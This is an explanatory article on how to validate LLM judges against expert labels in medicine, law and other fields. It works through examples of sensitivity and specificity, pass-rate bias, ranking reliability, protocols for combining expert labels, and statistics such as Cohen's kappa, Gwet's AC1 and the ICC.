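# How much validation an LLM judge needs before its scores can be trusted in medicine, law and other expert fields

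## What an LLM judge is and what it means to trust its scores

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the answers of another model, called the candidate model. It receives a question, the candidate's answer, and usually a rubric or a reference answer to compare against. It returns a verdict, which may be accept or reject, a score from one to five, or a preference between two answers. A criterion is one thing the judge has to decide about an answer, such as whether it names the right drug dose. In expert fields, the judge does work that a physician, lawyer or other expert would otherwise do, so the obvious test is how closely its verdicts match the expert's.

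Expert fields use LLM judges mainly because experts are scarce and their time is expensive. The answers are free text, so they can't be scored with a multiple-choice key. Older automatic metrics measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference text, not whether the answer is medically correct (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*). Without an LLM judge, a qualified person has to read the answers, and *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) gives figures on how long this takes. In VeriFact, a project that checks statements in hospital summaries against the patient's record, clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements, or about seven minutes per statement. In a study of record summaries, physicians took around ten minutes to grade each summary, while the judge took 22 seconds. Use has grown fast: *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*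 found 7 healthcare studies with LLM judges from 2024, 81 from 2025, and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

The saving from using an LLM judge is worth little if its verdicts are wrong, and accuracy on one task is weak evidence of accuracy on another. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2025) compared 11 models with human annotations on 20 datasets, a collection called JUDGE-BENCH. The models' reliability varied widely with the property being judged and the expertise of the human raters. Anyone who wants to use a judge on clinical or legal answers therefore has to test it on answers of the same kind.

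### The validation set

That test needs a validation set, meaning cases that both the experts and the judge have graded. Many papers call this a calibration set. The experts' grades determine an expert reference for each case, which is the label treated as correct, and validation compares the judge's verdict with it.

Experts disagree with each other, and the rule for combining their opinions into one label can greatly change a judge's measured agreement with them. Li and colleagues cite a study in which a judge's agreement was 0.83 when matching any one expert was enough, but 0.51 when it had to match the majority.

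A judge's agreement figure should also be compared with a human baseline, which is how well experts agree with one another, or one expert with the rest, on the same cases. This baseline varies hugely between tasks. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), three people marked short answers to trivia questions, and each matched the majority about 98.5% of the time. In VeriFact, clinicians agreed with each other on 88.5% of single claims drawn from machine-written text, but on only 66.6% of whole sentences written by a clinician. A judge with 80% agreement would therefore look poor on the trivia answers and rather good on the clinician-written sentences.

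### A judge with 90% agreement

Take 200 answers that a candidate model gave to clinical questions. Experts accept 160 of them and reject 40. The judge grades the same 200 answers without access to the experts' labels, with this result:

| | Experts accept | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 152 | 12 | 164 |
| Judge rejects | 8 | 28 | 36 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of answers experts accept that the judge also accepts, here 152 of 160, or 0.95. Specificity is the share of answers experts reject that the judge also rejects, here 28 of 40, or 0.70. Raw agreement is the share of all answers on which the judge and the experts give the same verdict, here 180 (152 + 28) of 200, or 0.90.

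The judge's 90% accuracy mostly reflects how it handles good answers, because four in five of the answers were good. A program that accepted every answer without reading it would be 80% accurate. The judge accepted 12 of the 40 bad answers, and catching bad answers is presumably the reason to use a judge.

### Single cases, pass rates and rankings

Whether that is good enough depends on whether people use the verdicts to decide single cases, report a model's pass rate, or rank models against each other. The same judge can be fit for one of these uses and unfit for another.

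In **single cases**, a verdict settles what happens to one answer, for instance whether a patient gets to see it. Errors on different answers can't offset each other, because each answer has its own reader. A judge that passes 30% of bad answers is hard to defend in medicine as the only safeguard. It could still be useful for triage, provided everyone understands that some of the answers it passes are faulty. A clinician who rereads only the 36 rejected answers will find 28 of the 40 faults with less than a fifth of the reading, but will miss the other 12.

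Suppose a developer wants to report the model's pass rate, the share of its answers that are acceptable. The experts accept 80% of the 200 answers, and the judge accepts 164, or 82%. The two rates differ by only two points even though the judge got 20 answers wrong, because the 8 good answers it rejected offset most of the 12 bad ones it accepted.

The cancellation is an accident of the mix. If experts would accept a share *p* of a model's answers, this judge will on average accept

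0.95*p* + 0.30(1 − *p*) = 0.30 + 0.65*p*.

The two rates coincide only when *p* is about 86%. The judge gives 62.5% to a weak model with half its answers acceptable, and about 92% to an excellent one with 95% acceptable. It therefore overrates bad models and slightly underrates very good ones, and a developer who validated it on a strong model would not discover this. Thakur and colleagues found similar gaps in practice when they had 13 judges (two of them simple text-matching rules) mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. Some judges agreed with the human marker on more than 90% of answers and still put a model's score more than 10 points away from the human one. Even the best judges were off by up to 5 points. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would surely do better on trivia, but the same arithmetic would still apply.

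A judge that gets every pass rate wrong may still put the models in the right order. Its expected score, 0.30 + 0.65*p*, rises with the true pass rate *p*, so a better model always gets a higher expected score. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that in accept-or-reject grading, an imperfect judge recovers the true ranking if it does better than chance and its error rates are the same for every candidate model, even when those rates are unknown. The proof assumes an unlimited supply of answers. With a limited supply, the order is less certain because the judge shrinks the differences between models. A true gap of 10 points becomes 6.5 in the judge's expected scores, which is harder to distinguish from noise.

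Two of the judges that Thakur and colleagues tested were mediocre at marking individual answers: Mistral 7B, a small language model, and a simple rule that marked an answer correct if it contained the exact text of the reference answer. Yet their rankings of the nine models correlated with the human ranking at 0.98 and 0.99, where 1 means the same order.

Ranking can also go wrong, because the theorem assumes equal error rates and a judge can easily break that condition by being more lenient with one model than with another. Suppose experts accept 80% of model A's answers and 75% of model B's. The judge has the error rates in the table for A's answers, but its specificity on B's answers is only 0.40. It will then accept 82% of A's answers and 86% of B's, ranking the worse model first. Ranking depends more on how the errors are distributed across models than on how many there are. *JuStRank*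 (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around this point, in which 48 combinations of judge model and scoring method ranked 63 systems. The better graders of single answers were not always the better rankers, though the single-answer scores came from another benchmark with somewhat different prompts, which may explain part of the mismatch.

Vossler and colleagues show that their guarantee fails once there are three or more score levels, even if the judge treats every model alike. Suppose answers are poor, fair or good, worth 1, 2 and 3 points, and the judge's only mistake, whichever model it is scoring, is to mark half of all fair answers as good. Model A gives only fair answers, so its true average is 2.0. Model B gives 60% good answers and 40% poor ones, so its true average is 2.2. The judge scores B correctly at 2.2 but gives A an average of 2.5. This reverses their order,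 because the judge's mistake affects only fair answers and only A gives those.

A judge can be good at ranking systems but poor at deciding single cases. The most recent evidence of this comes from general chat, not an expert field. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judge models re-decide 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. On single comparisons, two low-cost judges had a Cohen's kappa of just 0.27 and 0.30 with the human votes (kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). Yet both ranked the nine chat systems almost as the voters did, putting 34 of the 36 possible pairs in the same order. A third judge matched the voters on only 21 pairs, not much better than chance, and two larger, more expensive judges matched them on 30.

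Those low kappas are partly due to noise in the human votes. Each comparison has only one user's vote, so if that user has an unusual preference, the judge's disagreement counts as an error. This noise averages out over many votes, which helps the rankings look better than the individual verdicts. Still, Han and Kim preregistered a prediction that rankings would typically be reliable even when individual verdicts were poor, and the prediction failed. Some judges with poor individual verdicts rank well and others don't, and a user can't tell which kind they have without human labels.

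A judge's rank correlation also depends on which models are being ranked. The nine in the trivia study ranged from a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 to GPT-4 Turbo, so even a crude rule could detect the differences between them. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, argue that the usual tests of judges differ substantially from their use in model development, and examine pairs of systems that are closer in capability. A hospital choosing between two versions of the same product also has to compare similar systems, and a near-perfect rank correlation over a very mixed group of models is weak evidence that the judge can do this well.

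### How healthcare studies validate their judges

Published studies do little to validate their LLM judges. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 healthcare studies and counted the human experts who helped check each judge.

| Human experts | Studies |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| 1 to 4 | 21 |
| 5 to 19 | 10 |
| 20 or more | 5 |

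The median number of experts was two across all 49 studies, and three among the 36 that involved any. The count of 13 studies without experts is probably too high, because the review's supplement elsewhere lists seven of them as not specifying a number. The number that used no experts may be nearer six. Still, an unreported check gives readers almost no help in deciding whether to believe a judge's scores.

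The number of experts is a crude measure of a validation's quality. Three specialists who grade 500 answers each can support a better validation than twenty who grade five each, although a study with a single expert has no human baseline. What the experts did also matters. In some of the 49 studies, they produced reference answers or labels to compare with the judge's scores, which the MedJUDGE review regards as the strongest form of validation. In others, they rated the same outputs as the judge. In the weakest designs, they looked over a sample of the judge's output afterwards with no item-by-item comparison, so this kind of check can't produce a two-by-two table.

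Thirteen studies reported Cohen's kappa, 11 a Pearson or Spearman correlation, 5 Kendall's tau (a measure of how well two rankings match) and 4 an intraclass correlation, or ICC, a reliability measure for numerical ratings. None of these alone distinguishes accepting bad answers from rejecting good ones, and neither does raw agreement. In the larger 2026 review, of 134 healthcare studies, Li and colleagues found 13 that reported agreement with experts as a plain rate. The rates ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. The judge in the 200-answer example, at 0.90, would be above that median even though it passes three in ten bad answers.

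The MedJUDGE review also asks researchers to report agreement between experts before agreement between judge and experts. MedHELM, a medical benchmark with 49 clinician evaluators, shows why. The clinicians' ICC with one another was 0.43, and the ICC between its panel of LLM judges and the clinicians was 0.47. The panel therefore looks about as good as a clinician, though the second figure would look like a failed validation without the first. The low agreement among clinicians also suggests that their ratings may be an unreliable standard for validation.

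## Getting expert labels that can serve as the standard

Scoring a judge by its agreement with experts means treating their labels as correct. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, the judge's score falls when it gets those cases right and rises when it repeats the experts' mistakes. The labels' reliability depends on who gives them, how many people label each case, what those people can see while they work, and how the project settles disagreements.

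### Who labels, and what they can see

The right expert is someone qualified to judge the specific criterion. A pharmacist may be the best person to check a drug dose but a poor choice for deciding whether a discharge summary would help a surgeon. Less qualified people cost less, but their labels can make the judge look better than it is. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo compare two machine-written summaries of a medical text and pick the better one or call a tie. Four medical experts did the same task, as did two laypeople without medical education, who gave a joint answer. On the three simpler datasets, the judge matched the laypeople 64% of the time and the majority of the experts 51% of the time. Experts and laypeople matched each other on 38% of the pairs. A team that hired only laypeople would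 have reported the 64% figure, though the samples are small enough that some of the gap could be noise.

Qualified people also need a narrow question. All four experts had the same written guideline, yet Cohen's kappa between pairs averaged only 0.04 to 0.24 across the five datasets, not far above chance. One likely reason is that each expert had to combine coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance into a single preference, and could weigh them differently. Asking about one criterion at a time avoids the need to weigh them against each other.

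Experts should label answers without seeing each other's labels or knowing which model wrote each answer. An expert who knows that an answer came from the newer of two products may grade it more generously. Li and colleagues list hiding the source model among the remedies for bias in LLM judges, and the same precaution makes sense for people. Chen, Wen and Zulkernine hid the models' names from their experts and shuffled the order of the summaries.

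Hiding the judge's verdict is probably even more important. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) shows unusually clearly what happens when experts see it. The benchmark uses an LLM judge to grade answers to business school case questions against a checklist. To validate the judge, three people with experience grading such cases all graded the same ten answers. For each answer, they wrote their own checklist and gave a score before seeing the judge's checklist or score. These blind scores were within ten percentage points of the judge's scores in 40% of comparisons, and the rank correlation was 0.54. The graders were within ten points of each other in 46.7% of comparisons.

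The graders then read the judge's score and reasoning, and rated the score "acceptable" or "mainly acceptable" 96% of the time.

Both results come from the same people grading the same answers. Part of the difference is legitimate, because a grader who gave 70% may think 85% is also reasonable. But "mainly acceptable" is a low bar, and a written argument for a score makes the score easier to accept. Patel and colleagues collected the blind scores first and published both sets of figures, so readers can see the gap. A study that only asks experts to approve the judge's grades can't produce an equivalent of the 40% figure. A study that has to use this design should at least slip in some deliberately wrong grades and count how many the experts approve.

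### One expert or several

Some practitioners prefer a single expert. Willison (2024) summarises advice from the AI engineer Hamel Husain, who recommends finding one domain expert, asking them a yes/no question about each output, and having them explain every answer in writing. Husain prefers one person because it keeps the scores consistent. This is sensible for a company that wants its product to meet one trusted person's standard, and written explanations are useful however many experts there are. But an expert can also make the same mistake consistently, such as always overlooking drug interactions, and with only one set of labels, nobody can tell the expert's errors from the judge's.

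Suppose the verdict is accept or reject, and each expert is right on 85% of cases. A flawless LLM judge will then agree with a single expert on only 85% of cases. The other 15% are the expert's mistakes, but they count against the judge.

With three experts and a majority vote, the reference label is right when all three experts are right or exactly two are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939.

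The same flawless judge now agrees with the reference on about 94% of cases, and would agree on about 97% if the reference came from five experts. A judge that is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the experts', would agree with one expert on 78% of cases and with the majority of three on 85%, even though the judge itself has not changed.

The calculation depends heavily on the experts' errors being independent, which is doubtful if they learned from the same textbooks or work in the same hospital. For example, if a guideline has changed and none of the three experts has noticed, they might all give the same wrong label on 10% of cases. If each expert's overall accuracy is still 85%, each must be right on about 94% of the remaining cases, where their errors are still independent.

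| | All errors independent | Same error on 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| One expert is right | 85% | 85% |
| Two experts agree with each other | 74.5% | 90.6% |
| Majority of three is right | 93.9% | 89.2% |

With the shared error, the experts agree with each other more, but their majority is right less often. Someone who judged the labels only by how much the experts agree would trust the worse set. Hiring more experts of the same kind hardly helps, because the majority can be right on at most 90% of cases.

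Shared errors can also make the worse of two judges score higher. A judge that learned the old guideline from its training data but makes no other mistakes will agree with the majority on 99% of cases, while a judge that applies the new guideline and makes no mistakes will agree on only 89%.

Experts from different institutions are less likely to all miss the same thing. A team can also check some of the unanimous labels against an outside source, such as the current guideline or the patient's record. For accept-or-reject verdicts, rechecking only the cases where the judge disagreed with the panel can raise agreement but never lower it, because each label either stays the same or changes to match the judge. The reviewer should also get a random sample of cases where the judge and panel agreed, without being able to tell which cases are which.

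### Settling disagreements

The project needs a rule for handling cases where experts disagree. The table compares the usual rules. The hours are based on 500 cases at seven minutes per label, roughly the pace of VeriFact's clinicians, and on experts who are right 85% of the time and make errors independently.

| Protocol | Expert time | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Single expert | 58 hours | Any sign of the expert's own errors |
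| Majority of three | 175 hours | How close each vote was, if only the majority label survives |
| Third expert on disputes only | 132 hours | The third expert's view of cases where the first two agreed |
| Discussion to consensus | At least two experts' labelling time, plus meetings | The original disagreement, unless someone recorded it |
| Keeping all labels from three experts | 175 hours | None, but there is no single reference label |

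When experts choose between accept and reject, calling in a third expert only for disputes gives the same reference labels as a majority of three, because a third vote can't change the result once two experts agree. In the example, the first two disagree on 25.5% of cases, so this protocol saves about a quarter of the labeling work. The equivalence assumes that the third expert labels the disputed cases without seeing the first two opinions. An arbiter who reads them may side with the more senior colleague.

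The saving has a less obvious drawback, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They tested whether LLM judges notice when a small edit makes a scientific claim broader or stronger than the evidence allows. Human annotators first decided which edits did this, without knowing which sentence in each pair was the edited version or how any model had judged it. A third annotator labelled all 478 pairs instead of only settling disagreements between the other two, so each annotator could be compared with the others. Agreement between any two annotators ranged from 81% to 88%, so nobody stood out as careless.

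However, the annotators disagreed about one kind of edit, which inserted a short phrase to describe something in the sentence more precisely. In a batch of 46 such edits, one annotator said that 32 changed what the sentence claimed, while the other two almost never said so (3). This annotator had agreed with the others on 88% of the main batch. They probably disagreed here because the instructions didn't specify whether describing something more precisely changes the claim.

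When every annotator has labelled every case, it is easy to tell random slips from a systematic difference. Slips should be scattered across annotators and kinds of case, and extra votes tend to cancel them out, whereas a systematic difference is concentrated in one person and one kind of case, and extra votes only outnumber it. If the dissenting annotator had been an arbiter who saw only disputes, this reading of the instructions would hardly have shown up, because the other two rarely disagreed about these edits.

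Chen, Chen and colleagues also decided in advance to exclude any kind of edit with average agreement below 75% and report it as not measurable. Two of the twelve kinds fell below the threshold. The results therefore cover fewer kinds of edit, but readers know which ones were left out.

Discussion works best when the disagreement comes from a missed fact. If one physician spotted an allergy in the record and two didn't, a short conversation will produce a better label than a vote. Discussion helps less when the experts have different standards, because the most confident person may just win. Chen, Wen and Zulkernine used discussion among four annotators to decide which summaries contained factual errors. A project that uses discussion should record each expert's independent label first, because the unanimous labels it ends up with can't provide a human baseline.

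Keeping each expert's label is the safest default for a project that can afford three experts. The team can still compute a majority label or have the experts discuss their labels afterwards, and it will need the individual labels to test whether the judge could replace one of the experts.

### How a protocol can raise the agreement figure

Researchers often get clean labels by discarding the cases that experts disagree on. In *POET*, Das, Kero and colleagues (2026) built a system that suggests eligibility criteria (rules on who can take part) for clinical trials. An LLM judge scored each suggestion from 0 to 3 for similarity to the criterion in the real trial. Two clinicians scored 200 suggestions on the same scale and gave the same score to 145 of them. The researchers dropped the other 55, and the judge matched the clinicians on 112 of the remaining 145, or 77%.

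These numbers limit what the result for all 200 can be. When the clinicians disagree, the judge can match at most one of them, so its average agreement with a clinician is between 56% (112/200) and about 70% ((112 + 27.5)/200). The clinicians agreed with each other on 145 of the 200 (72.5%), so even in the best case the judge did slightly worse than the human baseline, although 77% seems to beat it.

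It is also hard to say which suggestions the 77% applies to. On a new trial, the judge has to score every suggestion, and nobody knows in advance which ones two clinicians would agree about.

Das and colleagues also report 88% agreement after merging the scores into two groups, 0–1 and 2–3. Merging them is reasonable if users only care whether a suggestion is close to the target. But the clinicians' scores should then be merged the same way before anyone decides which cases are disputed. A suggestion that one clinician scored 2 and the other scored 3 would no longer be disputed and would belong back in the set.

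The choice of standard can make an even bigger difference. The judge mentioned earlier, which Chen, Wen and Zulkernine used to compare medical summaries, scored 0.83 when it had to match any one expert and 0.51 when it had to match the majority. All four experts agreed on only 19% of the 246 pairs, and at least three agreed on 54%. When four experts are spread over three possible answers, almost any answer the judge gives will match at least one of them.

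A program that picked one of the three answers at random would match at least one expert on a third of the unanimous pairs, two thirds of the pairs where the experts gave two different answers, and every pair where they gave all three. For this panel, that comes to between 60% and 76% of all pairs. The judge's 83% is better than guessing, but only by 7 to 23 percentage points.

The experts' combined verdict was a tie on about 49% of the pairs, so a program that always answered "tie" would have scored about 0.49, close to the judge's 0.51. It would have beaten the judge on two of the five datasets. The reference label also doesn't distinguish equal quality from disagreement, because the majority rule records a tie both when experts thought the summaries equally good and when a panel split two against two.

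The judge's agreement with individual experts ranged from 37% to 51%. None of these figures is the definitive agreement rate, and each needs to be compared with agreement among the experts, calculated in the same way. For the 0.83, the comparison is how often one expert matches at least one of the other three.

### When more than one label is defensible

Some cases have more than one right label, although in the arithmetic so far each had only one, which experts sometimes missed. Two careful physicians could reasonably differ on whether a reply to a worried patient is reassuring enough, and each might admit that the other's verdict is fair. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate when its cases can have more than one correct rating.

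Raters can label an item by forced choice, where they must pick one option, or with a response set, where they mark every option that seems reasonable. A response set gives an accept-or-reject question three possible replies: accept, reject, or both. A "maybe" option can replace "both", provided the instructions tell raters to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable.

A forced-choice label mixes together what the rater considers defensible, any slip of attention, and the rater's habits when more than one option seems fine. Guerdan and colleagues write this as

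*O* = *F*(*Eθ*).

Here *θ* describes how common each response set would be if every rater answered carefully. The matrix *E* contains the probabilities of slips, *F* contains the probabilities of picking each option from a given response set, and *O* is the distribution of forced-choice answers that the researcher sees.

Different values of *θ* can produce the same *O*. Suppose seven of ten physicians accept an answer and three reject it. Seven may think it is clearly safe and three that it is clearly dangerous. Or all ten may think both verdicts are defensible, with seven leaning towards accepting. Or three might have misread an answer that all ten would accept on a careful reading. More labels would help with misreadings but wouldn't resolve a real disagreement over safety, where someone has to decide whose view counts.

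Forced choice can also lead a team to pick the wrong judge. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have one defensible verdict, and either verdict is defensible for the other 40. The experts are cautious, so they reject all 40 when they have to choose. Judge A gets 10 of the 60 clear cases wrong but also rejects the 40, so it agrees with the experts on 90% of the answers. Judge B gets all 60 clear cases right but accepts the 40, so it agrees on only 60%. A team that chooses by agreement would pick A, even though 10 of A's verdicts are wrong and all of B's are defensible.

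Suppose the experts and judges give response sets instead. If B marks both verdicts as defensible on the 40, it matches the experts on all 100 answers, while A still has its 10 errors. A hospital may want to reject doubtful answers, as the cautious experts did, and it can do this with an explicit rule that rejects anything B marks as "both". B would then make the same decisions as those experts on all 100 answers. Guerdan and colleagues turn response sets into decisions with a cutoff, which they regard as a policy choice. For example, a comment could count as toxic if at least half of raters would include "toxic" in their response set.

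The effect also appears with real models. In an experiment where five commercial models judged whether online comments were toxic, the judge chosen by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen using response sets. The final version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (NeurIPS 2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, and the largest gap there was 31%. These are worst cases, and a typical project may lose much less. The decomposition above also assumes that all raters have the same habits when forced to choose, which would be wrong for a panel with one cautious physician and one lenient one.

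In some cases, two verdicts are defensible because the criterion is vague, and rewriting the criterion is the easier fix. "Does the reply tell the patient when to seek urgent care?" leaves much less room for two answers than "Is the reply reassuring enough?" For the cases that remain, experts can give one verdict and tick a box if the other is also defensible. This adds little to the reading time and gives the team both a forced choice and a response set (all the verdicts the expert considers defensible) for every case.

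## Choosing a statistic for agreement

A judge can look excellent or mediocre on the same labels, depending on the statistic, because correctly calculated statistics can measure different things. In the 200-answer example, the judge's raw agreement with the experts is 0.90, Gwet's AC1 is 0.86, specificity is 0.70 and Cohen's kappa is 0.68.

### Accept-or-reject verdicts

Raw agreement, *A*, estimates how often the judge will match the experts on a similar mix of answers. However, two raters who each accept most answers will often agree even if neither reads them. Chance-corrected statistics estimate how much agreement, *C*, would arise this way, and then work out how much of the remaining room the raters filled:

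(*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

The result is negative if the raters agree less often than chance would predict. Kappa and AC1 both use this formula and differ only in how they estimate *C*.

Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement, *C*, by assuming that each rater assigns verdicts at random but at their own overall rates. If *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ are the shares of the judge's and the experts' verdicts in category *k*, then *C* = Σ *p*ₖ*q*ₖ. The judge accepts 82% of answers and the experts accept 80%, so by chance they would both accept an answer 65.6% of the time and both reject it 3.6% of the time, which gives a *C* of 0.692. With observed agreement of 0.90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692), or 0.68.

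Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement, here 0.10. *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected between two verdicts drawn at random from the pool of all verdicts, the judge's and the experts' combined. The pool has 400 verdicts, of which 324 are "accept", so *D*ₑ is 0.309 and alpha is 0.68. Alpha is almost identical to kappa here because the judge and the experts accept at similar rates. Alpha's main advantage is that it can handle more than two raters and missing labels, which suits a panel where not every physician graded every case.

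Gwet's AC1 uses

*C* = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (*q* − 1),

where πₖ is the average share of category *k* across the raters and *q* is the number of categories. With two verdicts this is 2π(1 − π), here 2 × 0.81 × 0.19, or 0.308. AC1 is therefore (0.90 − 0.308) / (1 − 0.308), or 0.86.

The estimates of chance agreement, 0.692 for kappa and 0.308 for AC1, add up to 1. This happens with two verdicts whenever the raters accept at about the same rate, so when one estimate is high, the other is low. That difference explains most of the gap between kappa and AC1. Kappa is based on the assumption that raters can easily agree by luck when most labels are the same. AC1 is based on the assumption that luck matters only when raters guess, and that they rarely guess when most labels are the same. We can't tell from the labels alone which assumption is right.

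Specificity avoids the issue because it ignores the 160 good answers.

| Statistic | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | How often does the judge match the experts on this mix of answers? |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | How far does agreement exceed that of two raters who keep their own acceptance rates but choose at random? |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.68 | How much less do raters disagree than if someone had shuffled all their labels? |
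| Gwet's AC1 | 0.86 | How far does agreement exceed what occasional guessing would produce? |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | What share of good answers does the judge accept? |
| Specificity | 0.70 | What share of bad answers does the judge reject? |

### Ordered and numerical scores

On a scale from one to five, giving a 4 where the expert gave a 5 is a smaller mistake than giving a 1. Plain kappa counts both as simple disagreements. Weighted kappa takes the distance into account:

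κ(w) = 1 − Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*o*ᵢⱼ / Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*e*ᵢⱼ.

Here *o*ᵢⱼ is the share of cases that the judge scored *i* and the expert scored *j*, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is the distance |*i* − *j*| for linear weights, or its square for quadratic weights. Under quadratic weights, a four-point miss counts 16 times as much as a one-point miss. Alpha can also weight disagreements by distance.

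AC2 is AC1 with partial credit for near misses. The credit for scores *i* and *j* is 1 − |*i* − *j*| / (*q* − 1) with linear weights, or 1 − (*i* − *j*)² / (*q* − 1)² with quadratic weights. *A* is the average credit, and *C* is *T* Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (*q*(*q* − 1)), where *T* is the sum of the credits over all *q*² possible pairs of scores.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is a common choice for numerical scores. When the same raters score every answer, it splits the variation in scores into real differences between answers (*V*), differences in how generous the raters are (*R*) and leftover error (*E*). The main forms of the ICC differ in whether they count differences in generosity as error and whether they measure the reliability of one rater or of the average of *k* raters.

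| | One rater | Average of *k* raters |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | *V* / (*V* + *E*) | *V* / (*V* + *E*/*k*) |
| Absolute agreement | *V* / (*V* + *R* + *E*) | *V* / (*V* + (*R* + *E*)/*k*) |

Averaging makes any set of ratings look more reliable. If the ICC for one rater is 0.50, the ICC for the average of three is 0.75, even though the individual ratings are the same. One judge of clinical summaries had an ICC of 0.818. If that figure described the average of two raters, the ICC for a single rater would be about 0.69. The single-rater ICC is the appropriate one for a judge that will grade alone, and the averaged ICC is relevant only if the judge's scores will be averaged with a physician's.

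Correlation measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the experts'. Pearson's *r* is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, and Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of answer pairs that the two raters order alike minus the share they order differently. None of these statistics shows whether the judge is uniformly too generous. That bias shows up in the mean signed error, which is the average of the judge's score minus the expert's.

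Suppose experts score 100 answers on a scale from 1 to 5, with 25 answers at each score from 1 to 4. The judge always gives one point more than the experts.

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0 |
| Kappa, unweighted | −0.23 |
| Kappa, linear weights | 0.33 |
| Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.71 |
| AC2, linear weights | 0.40 |
| AC2, quadratic weights | 0.77 |
| ICC, absolute agreement, one rater | 0.72 |
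| ICC, absolute agreement, average of two | 0.83 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |
| Pearson and Spearman correlation | 1.00 |
| Mean signed error | +1 point |

This judge scores every answer one point too high but ranks the answers perfectly. Someone comparing two models can ignore the extra point, because it affects both equally. It matters to a clinic that shows patients only answers scoring at least 4, because the judge passes 50 answers and the experts would pass 25. The mean signed error is the most useful statistic for that clinic, but it needs to be reported with a measure of the typical error size, because a judge that scored half the answers a point too high and half a point too low would have a mean signed error of zero.

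Real judges can also rank items much as humans do while giving them different scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) compared six LLM judges with human raters at Bloomberg Law, a legal research service. They scored how relevant a retrieved passage was to a legal query, from 1 to 4. Llama 2 70B gave the same score as the humans only 26% of the time, about as often as random guessing would, and its kappa was 0.07. But its Spearman correlation was 0.68, second only to GPT-4o's 0.73. The choice of weights also made a large difference. The judge based on Mistral had an AC2 of 0.50 with linear weights and 0.70 with quadratic ones.

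*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that screens LLM judges for both correlation and agreement with human scores. Three annotators and 54 LLM judges scored 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right against a reference answer. The screen first kept the 36 judges whose Pearson correlation with the average human score was at least 0.80. It then compared each judge's average kappa with the annotators to the annotators' average kappa with one another, which was 0.801. Of the 27 judges that passed, 23 were within one standard deviation of the human average and four were above that range. That standard deviation is unreliable because it comes from only three pairs of annotators.

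Han and colleagues justify the kappa step with a hypothetical judge that scores everything 0.3 points too low and so has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. The argument is sound, but none of their real judges behaved this way. Among the 36 that passed the correlation step, the lowest kappa was 0.709. The kappa step removed exactly the nine judges with the lowest correlations, so a correlation cutoff of 0.825 would have selected the same 27. Kappa is still worth computing, since the Bloomberg results show that it can diverge sharply from correlation.

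### When one label dominates

Suppose the judge from the 200-answer example keeps its sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.70, and only the share of good answers changes.

| Answers experts accept | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.5% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 90.0% | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 93.8% | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 98% | 94.5% | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

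The judge's ability to recognise good and bad answers is the same in every row, but as bad answers become rare, kappa falls by half and AC1 approaches 1. This is called the prevalence problem, and it matters in medicine because a good model's dangerous answers should be rare.

Kappa can be low even when raters agree almost unanimously. Chen and colleagues, who tested whether judges notice overstated scientific claims, included 55 edits that only made a sentence's style more formal. Their three annotators had a raw pairwise agreement of 0.976 on these edits, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was only 0.324. The figures fit a set in which 162 of the 165 labels were "no change" and the annotators disagreed about just two edits. Chance agreement was then about 0.964, and the two disagreements were enough to lose most of the remaining 0.036 between chance and perfect agreement.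 The study therefore set its threshold of 0.75 on raw agreement, because a kappa threshold would have excluded one of the clearest kinds of edit.

The same pattern appears among physicians. *Asking the Right Questions* (McCoy, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM to check whether machine-written consultation templates asked for the same information as templates written by specialists. Three physicians reviewed the LLM's matches. Their exact agreement with one another was 86.9%, with an AC1 of 0.904 and an alpha of 0.612. AC1 can't be higher than the agreement rate it corrects, so 86.9% is presumably the share of items on which all three agreed. Pairs of physicians would then have agreed about 91% of the time on average. These figures measure how consistent the physicians were with one another, not how well the LLM matched them.

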